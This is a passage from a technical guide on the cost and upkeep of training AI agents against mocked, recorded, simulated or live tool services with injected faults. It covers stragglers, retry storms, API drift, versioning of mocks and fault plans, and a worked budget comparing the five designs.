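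Waiting becomes expensive when it leaves GPUs idle. Suppose a trainer on 16 GPUs allows 128 rollouts at a time and each takes 6% longer. If this limit is the bottleneck, the run completes about 5% fewer rollouts an hour, while the GPUs still cost about $320 an hour. Raising the limit to 136 rollouts would restore the original pace for at most $1.60 an hour. However, the GPUs that run the model need enough memory to keep the context of the extra rollouts. Otherwise, they have to process that context again after each wait.

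### Stragglers

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every rollout in a batch before it updates the model, so even rare delays are expensive. If one rollout in 1,000 is delayed by ten minutes, 87% of batches of 2,048 rollouts contain at least one delayed rollout. Each such delay could leave all the GPUs idle for up to ten minutes, which costs about $54 with 16 GPUs.

In asynchronous training, a delayed rollout holds up the rest of its group, but the learner can continue with other groups. The delayed rollout mostly just occupies its own sandbox, which costs about three cents for ten minutes. In Amazon's warm-pool experiment, a training step took about 160 seconds, so an extra minute in a rollout that the learner is waiting for could lengthen the step by more than a third, unless another group finishes first.

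Asynchronous training can also change how often the model learns from faults. Groups with long delays finish later, so the earliest updates contain mostly fault-free rollouts. If the trainer discards outdated rollouts or stops before the last groups finish, it loses more rollouts with faults than without. An engineer who plans faults for a quarter of all rollouts might find them in only a fifth of the training data. It is therefore better to run long waits on the simulated clock and use real time limits only to catch sandboxes that have stopped responding.

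### Retry storms and shared mocks

When a shared service fails, its clients retry, and the extra requests can keep it from recovering. Before they built Sandman, Yan and colleagues used a managed Amazon service that accepted up to 30 stop-session requests a second. When many rollouts ended at once, these requests reached about 117 a second. They included retries, with clients trying to stop the same session 8 to 13 times, and rollouts timed out.

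Retries alone don't fix an overload. In a test that sent 10,000 creation requests at once through agent-sandbox, its default client delivered 1,124 usable sandboxes. Adding retries raised this to 6,459. All 10,000 requests succeeded only when the client also limited how fast it sent them.

A mock service that many rollouts share could fail in the same way. Suppose 2,048 rollouts use one mock airline that can handle 500 requests a second. If each rollout sends a request every ten seconds, the mock receives about 205 a second. If the mock then crashes briefly and every client library makes up to five attempts per request, the load can rise to about 1,024 requests a second, twice what the mock can handle. After it restarts, many requests still time out and the retries keep it overloaded, so every rollout experiences a long, unplanned outage.

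Random waits between retries would spread the load, but the engineer may want to keep the client library's settings as they are in deployment. Giving each rollout its own mock leaves those settings unchanged, and one agent's retries can then overload only its own mock.

The extra memory is manageable if the mock is small. A Python mock with a SQLite database might need 50 megabytes, which fits in the unused part of an 8 GiB reservation. On DSec, 380,000 copies would need 19 terabytes, or about 8% of the memory. A mock with a full database server that needs a gigabyte would not fit, because the copies would need 380 terabytes and DSec has 250.

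On Kubernetes, the mock can run in its own container in the same pod (a group of containers that run together) as the agent's container. Containers in a pod share a network address, so the mock doesn't need its own. Their files are separate, so an agent with root access can't simply open the mock's database.

If a mock depends on a large dataset, such as a flight catalogue of several gigabytes, all rollouts on a machine can read one shared copy. Each mock then keeps only its own bookings, clock and fault counters in a small private database. But if the shared catalogue becomes unavailable, every search on that machine fails.

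## Keeping mocks and recordings up to date

A mock or a recording copies a live service as it was on one day. When the provider changes the service, the copy keeps working, so the training logs don't show that the agent is practising on an outdated version.

### What goes stale

| What changes | Example in the booking task | Effect of training on the old copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fields and endpoints | The airline renames `passenger` to `traveller` | The agent practises a request that the airline now rejects |
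| Authentication | A permanent key gives way to a token that expires every hour | The agent never practises refreshing a token |
| Rate-limit rules | The limit falls from 60 requests a minute to 30 | The agent learns to search too fast |
| Error wording | "Rate limit exceeded" becomes "quota exhausted" | The agent may not recognise the new message |
| Recorded facts | Fares and timetables change | Little, if the simulated date is old too |

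Renamed fields may do less harm than they seem to, because a deployed agent reads the tool's current schema before calling it. Schemas often omit rate limits and token lifetimes, so the agent can learn these only from the service's behaviour.

Behaviour can also change while the schema stays the same, so comparing schemas may miss the change. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared releases of several MCP servers. In DBHub, a database server, version 0.22.2 let a certain call change the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 had the same schema but refused the call with a new error, READONLY_VIOLATION.

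Results on ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark that ran agents against thousands of public APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI, changed over time as the APIs did. Guo and colleagues blame developers' updates, changes in underlying behaviour and unreliable connections. Their 2024 benchmark, StableToolBench, relied on stored and simulated responses instead. When they later collected fresh data for MirrorAPI, they had to download the documentation again and test which APIs still responded. They also discarded responses that contradicted the documentation, which was often poorly written.

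### How often services change

*How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024) compared successive specifications of 3,075 web APIs and found 506,273 changes. About a third would break existing clients, and another third might, depending on how tolerant the client is. However, 927 of the APIs never made a clearly breaking change. The sample leaves out APIs that never released a new version, so it overstates how much a typical API changes. The ratio of breaking to non-breaking changes also depends on the method, and Serbout's doctoral thesis puts it at 2.44.

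The change most relevant to fault training is a new error status in an operation's listed responses, which developers added in 704 of the APIs. The study counts this change as non-breaking. Old requests still work, so an alert for breaking changes would not fire, but the mock now lacks a failure that the real service can return.

MCP servers also change a lot, though unevenly. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 565 pairs of successive sampled releases from 39 servers. The official reference servers had 87 changes to existing tools' input schemas across 337 pairs, while popular third-party servers had 1,110 across 228 pairs. Of these 1,197 changes, 580 left every old call valid. Another 807 updates changed a tool's description but not its input schema.

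Tool descriptions are worth copying exactly, because the agent uses them to plan. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise 123 servers in ways modelled on real updates. In one case, the revised description of a train-ticket tool mentioned that a second tool could look up station codes. The agent then searched only between two stations instead of between the two cities, and its score fell from 10 out of 10 to 5.

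Hosted servers also disappear. The same team tested servers on Smithery, the registry that *Firefly* drew on, every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Some of the recordings in *Firefly* may therefore be impossible to repeat, although Lu and colleagues selected their servers more strictly.

Providers seldom give useful warning of breaking changes. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) examined 251 API versions that introduced breaking changes. In 87.3% of cases, the previous version's specification had marked no operation as deprecated. Of 219 APIs with deprecated parts, three warned callers through response headers or error codes. Version numbers are also unreliable, since 1,970 of the APIs Serbout and Pautasso studied released at least one breaking change as a minor update or a patch.

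### A simple model of staleness

Suppose each endpoint changes at an average rate of λ times a year, at random moments. The probability that it has changed at least once after *t* years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

With λ = 0.5, about 22% of endpoints have changed after six months. A task becomes outdated sooner, because it may depend on several endpoints. The booking task, for example, uses four: search, hold, confirm and fetch the itinerary.

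| Age of the copy | One endpoint has changed | At least one of four has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 4% | 15% |
| 3 months | 12% | 39% |
| 6 months | 22% | 63% |
| 12 months | 39% | 86% |

The rate of 0.5 is an assumption, and an engineer should replace it with a count from the service's own release history. The model also assumes that the rate stays constant, that endpoints change independently and that every change matters.

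Real APIs change at an uneven rate. In *A Large-scale Empirical Assessment of Web API Size Evolution*, di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022) collected 163,953 API descriptions from GitHub and found bursts of edits separated by long quiet periods. Some descriptions changed again after more than three years without an edit. If the 0.5 changes a year arrive in bursts of five, an endpoint has a burst once in ten years on average, and only 5% of endpoints have changed after six months, though those few have changed a lot. Likewise, if the airline always updates its four endpoints together, the figure for the booking task falls from 63% to 22%.

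Because services change in bursts, updating on a fixed schedule is inefficient. It is better to run a lightweight check every week, and to check a service more often for a while after its first change.

### The maintenance procedure

The cheapest check compares the live service's current specification with the one behind the mock. Serbout and Pautasso compared specifications with oasdiff, an open-source program that an engineer can schedule to run every night. For fault training, the nightly check should flag new error codes, authentication and descriptions as well as breaking changes. Automatic comparison of schemas can miss differences. In a benchmark by Ameur and colleagues, a standard library wrongly reported in 37 of 314 comparisons that every value allowed by one schema was also allowed by another. Their corrected checker made no such mistake but left 17 undecided.

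A contract test sends the same request to the mock and the live service and compares the responses. It can catch changes in behaviour that no specification shows, if one of its requests triggers them. The comparison should cover status codes, field names, types and error formats, but not values that vary between identical requests, which the engineer can find by sending each live request twice. Lu and colleagues note that some tools, such as fortune tellers, return something different on every call.

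Sending 20 requests to each tool would give an 88% chance of catching a change that affects one request in ten. For *Firefly*'s 993 tools, with every request sent twice, this would take about 40,000 live calls. They would cost about $200 at $5 per 1,000 calls and take under seven hours at 100 calls a minute.

Tests of failures need more care. A request with an invalid date or an unknown flight costs nothing to send, but a test booking made without a test account buys a real seat. Exceeding a rate limit on purpose may breach the provider's terms. Testers can't cause an outage at the provider, so the wording of outage errors has to come from logs of real use.

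When a test finds that a recording differs from the live service, the engineer re-records a sample of requests to see how far the change extends. Replacing single responses is risky because a new search result may list a flight that the old itinerary doesn't contain, so all the calls behind a task should come from the same session.

New recordings can also make the stored answers wrong. Each answer in *Firefly* comes from one observed response, so a task about the weather needs a new answer whenever the recording changes. If every task relied on two tools and each tool changed at the assumed rate, 39% of the 5,144 tasks would need rework within six months. At the original cost of about $9 per task, the rework would cost around $18,000. The actual cost is probably lower, since the team could repeat known calls instead of exploring again.

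### Versioning the mock with its fault plans

After each update, the engineer should save the mock under a new version number, together with its tool descriptions, starting data, simulated start date, fault plans, verifier and reference solutions. The record should also name the live version that the mock imitates. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends that servers report their version when a client connects, which would make the live version easy to log.

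Fault plans belong in the same version because a change in the interface can change their effect without raising an error. If the injector hashes the tool's name and arguments to decide which calls fail, renaming the `passenger` argument changes the hash of every booking call. At a fault rate of 5%, about 95% of the bookings that used to fail now succeed, and other bookings fail instead. The engineer can prevent this by hashing fixed internal names. Renaming can also disable a silent fault. If a plan raises the value of `price` and the airline renames that field `total`, the injector may log a fault without having changed anything.

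The last step is to rerun the reference solutions under every fault plan, as was done before the first training run. An index of which tasks use which tools limits the rerun to the tasks the update affects.

| Step | What software can do | What a person has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare specifications | Find and classify most differences | Decide which undocumented rules may have changed too |
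| Run contract tests | Send requests and compare responses | Choose requests that are safe and permitted |
| Re-record a sample | Repeat the calls and remove personal data | Check the provider's terms and a sample of the new answers |
| Update the mock | Draft the code with a language model | Review changes to state, limits and permissions |
| Rerun reference solutions | Run every task and plan | Find out whether the mock, the task or the plan is at fault |

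No published study appears to measure how many hours teams spend keeping mocks current. The closest evidence comes from Kim and Kang, who wrote four profiles, which are sets of reviewed rules for working out a tool's effects from its source code. Of 32 official releases, 29 required no release-specific changes to the profiles, and three went to a person for review. However, reading source code is different work from maintaining a mock, and many providers don't publish their source code.

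At the assumed rate, a library of 993 tools would have about 500 changes a year. If one change in ten needed a person, based on Kim and Kang's ratio, and each of those took two hours, upkeep would take 100 hours a year. If every change took a person two hours, upkeep would take 1,000 hours, more than half of one engineer's working year.

### Updating images layer by layer

An updated tool still has to reach every sandbox that uses it. DSec reduces the work this takes by keeping base images, workspaces and toolkits in separate layers. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images, which hold the operating system, and 102,171 workspaces, which hold task files, and the platform served 103 toolkits, such as the program that runs the agent.

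If each workspace and its toolkits formed a single image, updating *k* toolkits across *N* workspaces could take up to *k* × *N* rebuilds. For two toolkits and all 102,171 workspaces, that is about 204,000 rebuilds, or 3,400 machine-hours at one minute each. The total would be lower if some images didn't contain both toolkits or if one rebuild updated both. With separate layers, the engineer rebuilds only the two toolkits.

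When a sandbox starts, Huang and colleagues use a Linux feature called overlayfs to merge the layers' files into one directory tree. The agent's changes go into a writable layer on top. Mounting a toolkit's directory inside the sandbox instead would hide any files already at that location. The mock airline can also be a layer, in its own container.

Separate layers don't guarantee that every combination works. For example, a new toolkit may need a newer version of Python than an old base image contains. At the speed of Yan and colleagues' preflight check, testing one task on each of the 11,266 base images would take roughly 700 to 1,600 sandbox-hours and cost $70 to $320 at Sandman's prices.

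### Updating for realism or freezing for comparison

Every update makes the mock more realistic but also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. In MCPEvol-Bench, Liu and colleagues ran three models on current and historical versions of real servers, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Model | Current versions | Historical versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.56 | 6.63 |
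| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.33 | 6.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.40 | 7.10 |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the current versions and lower on the historical ones. Its lead on the current versions is small and could be chance, because there were only 86 tasks. But the drops of up to 12% are as large as many gains from training, so a team that updated its mocks halfway through a run could mistake the effect of the update for progress, or miss real progress.

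The simplest policy is to freeze one version throughout an experiment and update between experiments. At each update, the engineer evaluates the same trained model on the old and new mocks to measure how much the update alone moves the score. Measuring a five-point shift reliably takes about 1,500 rollouts on each version. Keeping a small evaluation set on the oldest version also allows comparisons across several updates.

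Freezing requires software that still runs. Liu and colleagues had to exclude many historical servers because their dependencies no longer worked. Ameur and colleagues installed each release with the dependencies available on its publication date, and 91.9% of the sampled releases started and answered. Saving the built image avoids the problem for mocks and for servers that run locally. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) notes that earlier versions of a web API become inaccessible after the provider shuts them down, so for a service that only its provider hosts, the recordings may be all that remains.

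A team can also train on several versions at once, so the agent learns to read the current schema instead of memorising one. All rollouts in a group should then use the same version, because GRPO compares their rewards.

Old versions also let engineers simulate a realistic fault, in which the service changes after the agent decides on a call but before the call runs. Kim and Kang reproduced this with GitHub's MCP server. Version 1.4 creates a private repository when the call doesn't specify visibility, while version 1.3 creates a public one. When the operators rolled the server back during a delay for approval, a call the model had written for version 1.4 ran on version 1.3 and requested a public repository. An engineer with both versions of a mock can switch between them during a rollout and reward the agent for specifying the visibility or checking the result.

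## Comparing the designs in a worked budget

A team that supplies tool responses from a live service behind a fault-injecting proxy has little to build or maintain, but it pays for every call. A mock costs far more at the start and almost nothing per call afterwards.

### One equation for five designs

The same equation covers a live service, a hand-built mock, a generated mock, a simulator model and record-and-replay:

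$$C = B + mM + Np + Hs + Wg$$

The example run has 100 training steps of ten minutes each on 32 GPUs. Each step has 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each, the batch size that Chen and colleagues used for NoisyAgent. At 20 tool calls per rollout, each step makes 40,960 calls. Twenty calls per rollout is a demanding assumption, because their 8-billion-parameter agents averaged fewer than 14 on retail tasks, even with disturbances.

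For hardware, Yan and colleagues used Amazon's list prices of $160.65 an hour for eight B200 GPUs and $4.75 an hour for a machine with 96 virtual processors, which took effect on 1 October 2026. For calls, *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) gives the price of Google's search API as $5 per 1,000 queries, or half a cent each, after a free allowance. Duffel charges the same for each flight search beyond 1,500 per booking (*What is Excess Search*).

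| Term | Meaning | Value in the example | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *B* | Building | Engineer's hours at $100 each, plus any fees | Assumed |
| *M*, *m* | Upkeep per month, and months in use | Engineer's hours at $100 each, for one month | Assumed |
| *N* | Tool calls | 4.1 million | Real batch size, assumed calls per rollout |
| *p* | Price per call | $0.005 for a live service | Published |
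| *H* | Sandbox-hours | 34,100, plus time spent waiting for tools | Assumes ten-minute rollouts |
| *s* | Price per sandbox-hour | $0.20 | List price, divided by share of memory |
| *W* | Accelerator-hours lost to waiting | Depends on the design | Estimated from tool delays |
| *g* | Price per accelerator-hour | $20 | Published |

The hourly rate for engineers is the least reliable number here, so each team should substitute its own. The equation leaves out the cost of tasks, verifiers and fault plans, which every design needs. It also leaves out the GPU time that training would use anyway, about $10,700 in this example.

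### When a mock becomes cheaper than a live service

Suppose a mock costs $20,000 to build and $0.0001 per call. It becomes cheaper than a live service at $0.005 per call after

$$N = \frac{20{,}000}{0.005 - 0.0001} \approx 4.08 \text{ million calls}$$

or about 100 steps. At $100 an hour, $20,000 buys 25 working days, enough to write a typical environment by hand and test it for a week. The price per call is too high for a small mock. If a call uses ten milliseconds of one processor, it costs less than a millionth of a dollar at Amazon's prices. Correcting this moves the break-even point only from 100 steps to 98.

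The proxy in front of the live service also takes engineering time. If an engineer needs 40 hours to set it up, block other routes out of the sandbox and manage credentials, the mock costs only $16,000 more to build than the proxy and breaks even after 80 steps.

A generated mock breaks even much sooner. Model fees are a very small part of its cost. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports $0.59 per environment, close to the dollar or less in the libraries described earlier, and $0.05 for each attack built into an environment. Tailoring a silent fault to a task is similar work, so 3,200 faults might cost $160. Almost all the expense is the engineer's time spent checking the code and adding undocumented rules. If that takes 60 hours, the generated mock costs $2,000 more than the proxy and breaks even after ten steps.

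Published costs for live search are much lower than the $205 a step in this example. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) spent about $350 on search calls over 50 GRPO steps, or $7 a step. At that rate, a $20,000 mock would take nearly 2,900 steps to pay for itself. They estimate that search calls for other teams' runs cost from just over $360, for ASearcher, to more than $4,300. These estimates are rough, since *SearchGym* (2026) puts ASearcher at over $500. A team that trains one search agent once can usually just pay for the searches, if the provider allows enough of them.

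Training on live phone apps can cost more than generating copies of them. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares training on real WeChat mini-apps, which run inside the Chinese messaging app, with training on model-generated web copies. A rented cloud phone costs $0.17 a minute and an average rollout took 13.6 minutes, or about $2.32 per rollout. Generating all 1,118 copies cost $302.12, which the savings on phone rental would cover after about 130 rollouts. For 12,000 rollouts, the team estimates a saving of over $28,000.

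That comparison leaves out the team's own labour and treats local computing as free. About 17% of the copies still failed their own tests after five attempts, and the team used them anyway. Even so, agents trained on the copies completed 63 of 149 tasks on real apps, compared with 61 for agents trained on the real apps. An interaction with a copy took 0.42 seconds instead of 4.81, but complete rollouts were only 2.2 times as fast, because generating the model's text and other overhead took most of the remaining time.

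### When a rate limit matters more than the price

Making 40,960 calls in ten minutes requires an average of 68 calls a second. If the provider allows fewer, the step takes longer, and with a synchronous trainer the GPUs then sit idle at $640 an hour.

| Provider's limit | Time for one step's calls | Cost of idle GPUs per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 68 calls a second | 10 minutes | $0 |
| 30 calls a second | 23 minutes | $136 |
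| 100 calls a minute | 6.8 hours | $4,260 |

Below about 23 calls a second, the idle GPUs cost more than the calls. At 100 calls a minute, the limit that Ren and colleagues give as an example for web search, a 100-step run would take four weeks and waste $426,000 of GPU time, more than any discount on the calls could save.

The request rate can also peak above the average. If all 2,048 rollouts send their first request within ten seconds, the service receives 205 requests a second. Zhou and colleagues warn that such bursts can trigger rate limits or failures. These faults are accidental and most common when many rollouts happen to start together.

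Slower training requires fewer calls per second. Chen and colleagues' runs with an 8-billion-parameter model took 43 to 72 minutes per step. At that pace, the same calls would average 9 to 16 a second, still at least five times the limit of 100 a minute.

The managed sandbox service that Yan and colleagues used before Sandman also limited commands to 30 a second by default, though the team obtained a higher limit. If each tool call is a command in such a sandbox, the workload exceeds the default even when every service is a mock.

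Providers can also restrict how customers use a service. In *Is there any limit to how many searches I can make*, Duffel tells travel agents without airline-industry (IATA) accreditation to stay within the ratio at which fees begin. It also says its service may not suit products that search heavily, such as fare-comparison sites, so the engineer should ask for permission before building on it.

### Simulators and recordings on the same workload

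A simulator model replaces the search provider's fee with the cost of GPU time. *ZeroSearch* (2025) compared the two costs for about 64,000 searches over 12 hours of training. A commercial search API would have cost $586.70, while simulators with 3 to 14 billion parameters cost $17.70 to $70.80 in rented GPUs. At 2025 prices, that is roughly 0.9 cents per search for the API and 0.03 to 0.11 cents for the simulators.

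The simulator's GPUs were busy during rollouts but mostly idle while the trainer updated the model. The paper suggests sharing one simulator server between several training runs.

A simulator also has a rate limit. At the speeds assumed earlier for a 14-billion-parameter model, one accelerator handles about 3.7 calls a second, so 68 calls a second require 19 accelerators. Each response costs about 0.15 cents if the accelerators are always busy, and twice as much if they are idle half the time. The agent also waits longer for responses, since 20 calls at 7.5 seconds each add two and a half minutes to a rollout, compared with 50 seconds for a live search API.

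With record-and-replay, the team pays for live calls only once. If the run uses 3,200 different tasks and a stronger model attempts each one five times, the recording takes 320,000 calls and costs $1,600. At 100 calls a minute it takes 53 hours, but no training GPUs sit idle. Code can match structured requests to recorded ones almost for free. If half the calls went to a language model for matching, as in *Firefly*, they could add up to $3,100 at the simulator's price.

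### Changing the inputs

**Number of services.** Each added service raises the building cost but not necessarily the total number of calls. If the same 40,960 calls per step are spread evenly over 100 services, each service gets about 410. A $20,000 mock of one service takes about 10,000 steps to pay for itself, and mocking all 100 costs $2 million. Generated mocks with 60 hours of checking each would cost $600,000 in total. With two hours each, they would cost $20,000 in total and break even after about 100 steps, but more bugs would remain. A simulator needs little more than a schema for each additional tool, so its advantage grows with the number of services.

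**Share of writes.** Bookings cost far more than searches. Supergood, a website that grades APIs, lists Duffel's price as $3 per flight order plus 1% of the order's value, so one order costs as much as 600 searches beyond the free allowance, before the fare. Each order also includes 1,500 free searches, so only the orders cost money in the second and third rows below.

| Rollouts that book a flight | Duffel's fees per step | Steps until a $20,000 mock pays for itself |
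| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $205 | 100 |
| 10% | $614 | 33 |
| All | $6,144 | 3.3 |

These figures leave out the 1% charge and the tickets. According to Supergood, Duffel offers test tokens, so an agent can practise booking without buying a seat. A team that uses them is training on Duffel's own imitation of its service, and probably can't reset it or give each rollout a private copy.

Suppose a mock needs five hours of upkeep a month and the live connection needs one. The four extra hours cost $400, about as much as the live calls for two training steps, so a team that uses the mock for fewer than two steps a month never recovers the cost of building it. At 100 steps a month, the hand-built mock saves nearly $20,000 a month after it is finished.

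A higher fault rate leads to more calls. NoisyAgent's trained 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 6.7 calls on undisturbed retail tasks and 11.4 on disturbed ones, an increase of 70%. If half the rollouts have faults and show the same increase, the total rises by 35%, to 55,300 calls a step. The live service then costs $276 a step and has to handle 92 calls a second. This estimate is probably high for tool faults alone, because the disturbed tasks also included awkward users.

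Each extra call also needs another turn from the model. If GPU time also rises by 35%, the run costs about $3,700 more with any of the five designs. Using a model to write the faults, as in NoisyAgent, adds more to the cost, whereas coded faults cost almost nothing to produce.

### The five designs side by side

The table applies the equation to 100 steps within one month. It assumes one service, no purchases, no binding rate limit and a synchronous trainer. An asynchronous trainer could overlap much of the waiting with other work.

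| Design | Building | Upkeep | Calls | Sandboxes | Waiting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live service behind a proxy | $4,000 | $100 | $20,500 | $7,400 | $900 | $32,900 |
| Hand-built mock | $20,000 | $500 | $400 | $6,800 | About $0 | $27,700 |
| Generated mock | $6,000 | $500 | $400 | $6,800 | About $0 | $13,700 |
| Simulator model | $4,000 | $200 | $6,200 | $8,500 | $2,700 | $21,600 |
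| Record-and-replay | $7,600 | $700 | $400 | $6,800 | About $0 | $15,500 |

The generated mock costs less than the hand-built one only because of the assumption that an engineer needs 60 hours to check a generated mock but 200 to write one by hand. The difference in cost between the generated mock and the recording is too small to be meaningful. All the totals are also small compared with the cost of a slower training run. At $20 an hour, the 2,300 to 3,800 GPU-hours that Chen and colleagues needed for 100 steps would cost $46,000 to $77,000. If a cheaper design teaches the wrong behaviour, having to train again would wipe out the savings.

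Many teams will want to combine designs. For the booking task, a generated mock can handle holds, bookings and itineraries, while recorded responses supply read-only information such as airport guides. Teams can also change the design between training and testing. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains an agent on a fixed snapshot of the web and then tests it with live search. Using live read-only tools for the last five of 100 steps would cost about $1,000 in calls.

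Sometimes the best choice is not to inject faults during training. Suppose a company finds in its logs that 2% of tasks meet a fault that reaches the agent, and that the agent already recovers in half of them. Perfect fault training could then raise the success rate by at most one percentage point. A retry rule in the tool's code may achieve most of that gain and take only a few hours to write. Rare faults can still justify the training if they lead to expensive mistakes, such as the agent buying a second ticket. The team can test the agent on one batch of rollouts with injected faults before deciding.

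| Choice | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- |
| Live service behind a proxy | The agent only reads, the run is short, and the provider permits the volume and speed |
| Hand-built mock | A few important services have complicated rules, and the team will train on them for months |
| Generated mock | The agent changes data, the documentation is good, and an engineer can check the code |
| Simulator model | The agent uses many read-only tools, or tools that nobody can rebuild in code |
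| Record-and-replay | The agent makes a narrow range of read-only requests, and the team will reuse the recording |
| Mixed design | Some tools change data and others only read it, or the team wants a final stage on live tools |
| No fault injection in training | Faults are rare and cheap, ordinary code already handles them, or the agent can't yet do the task without faults |
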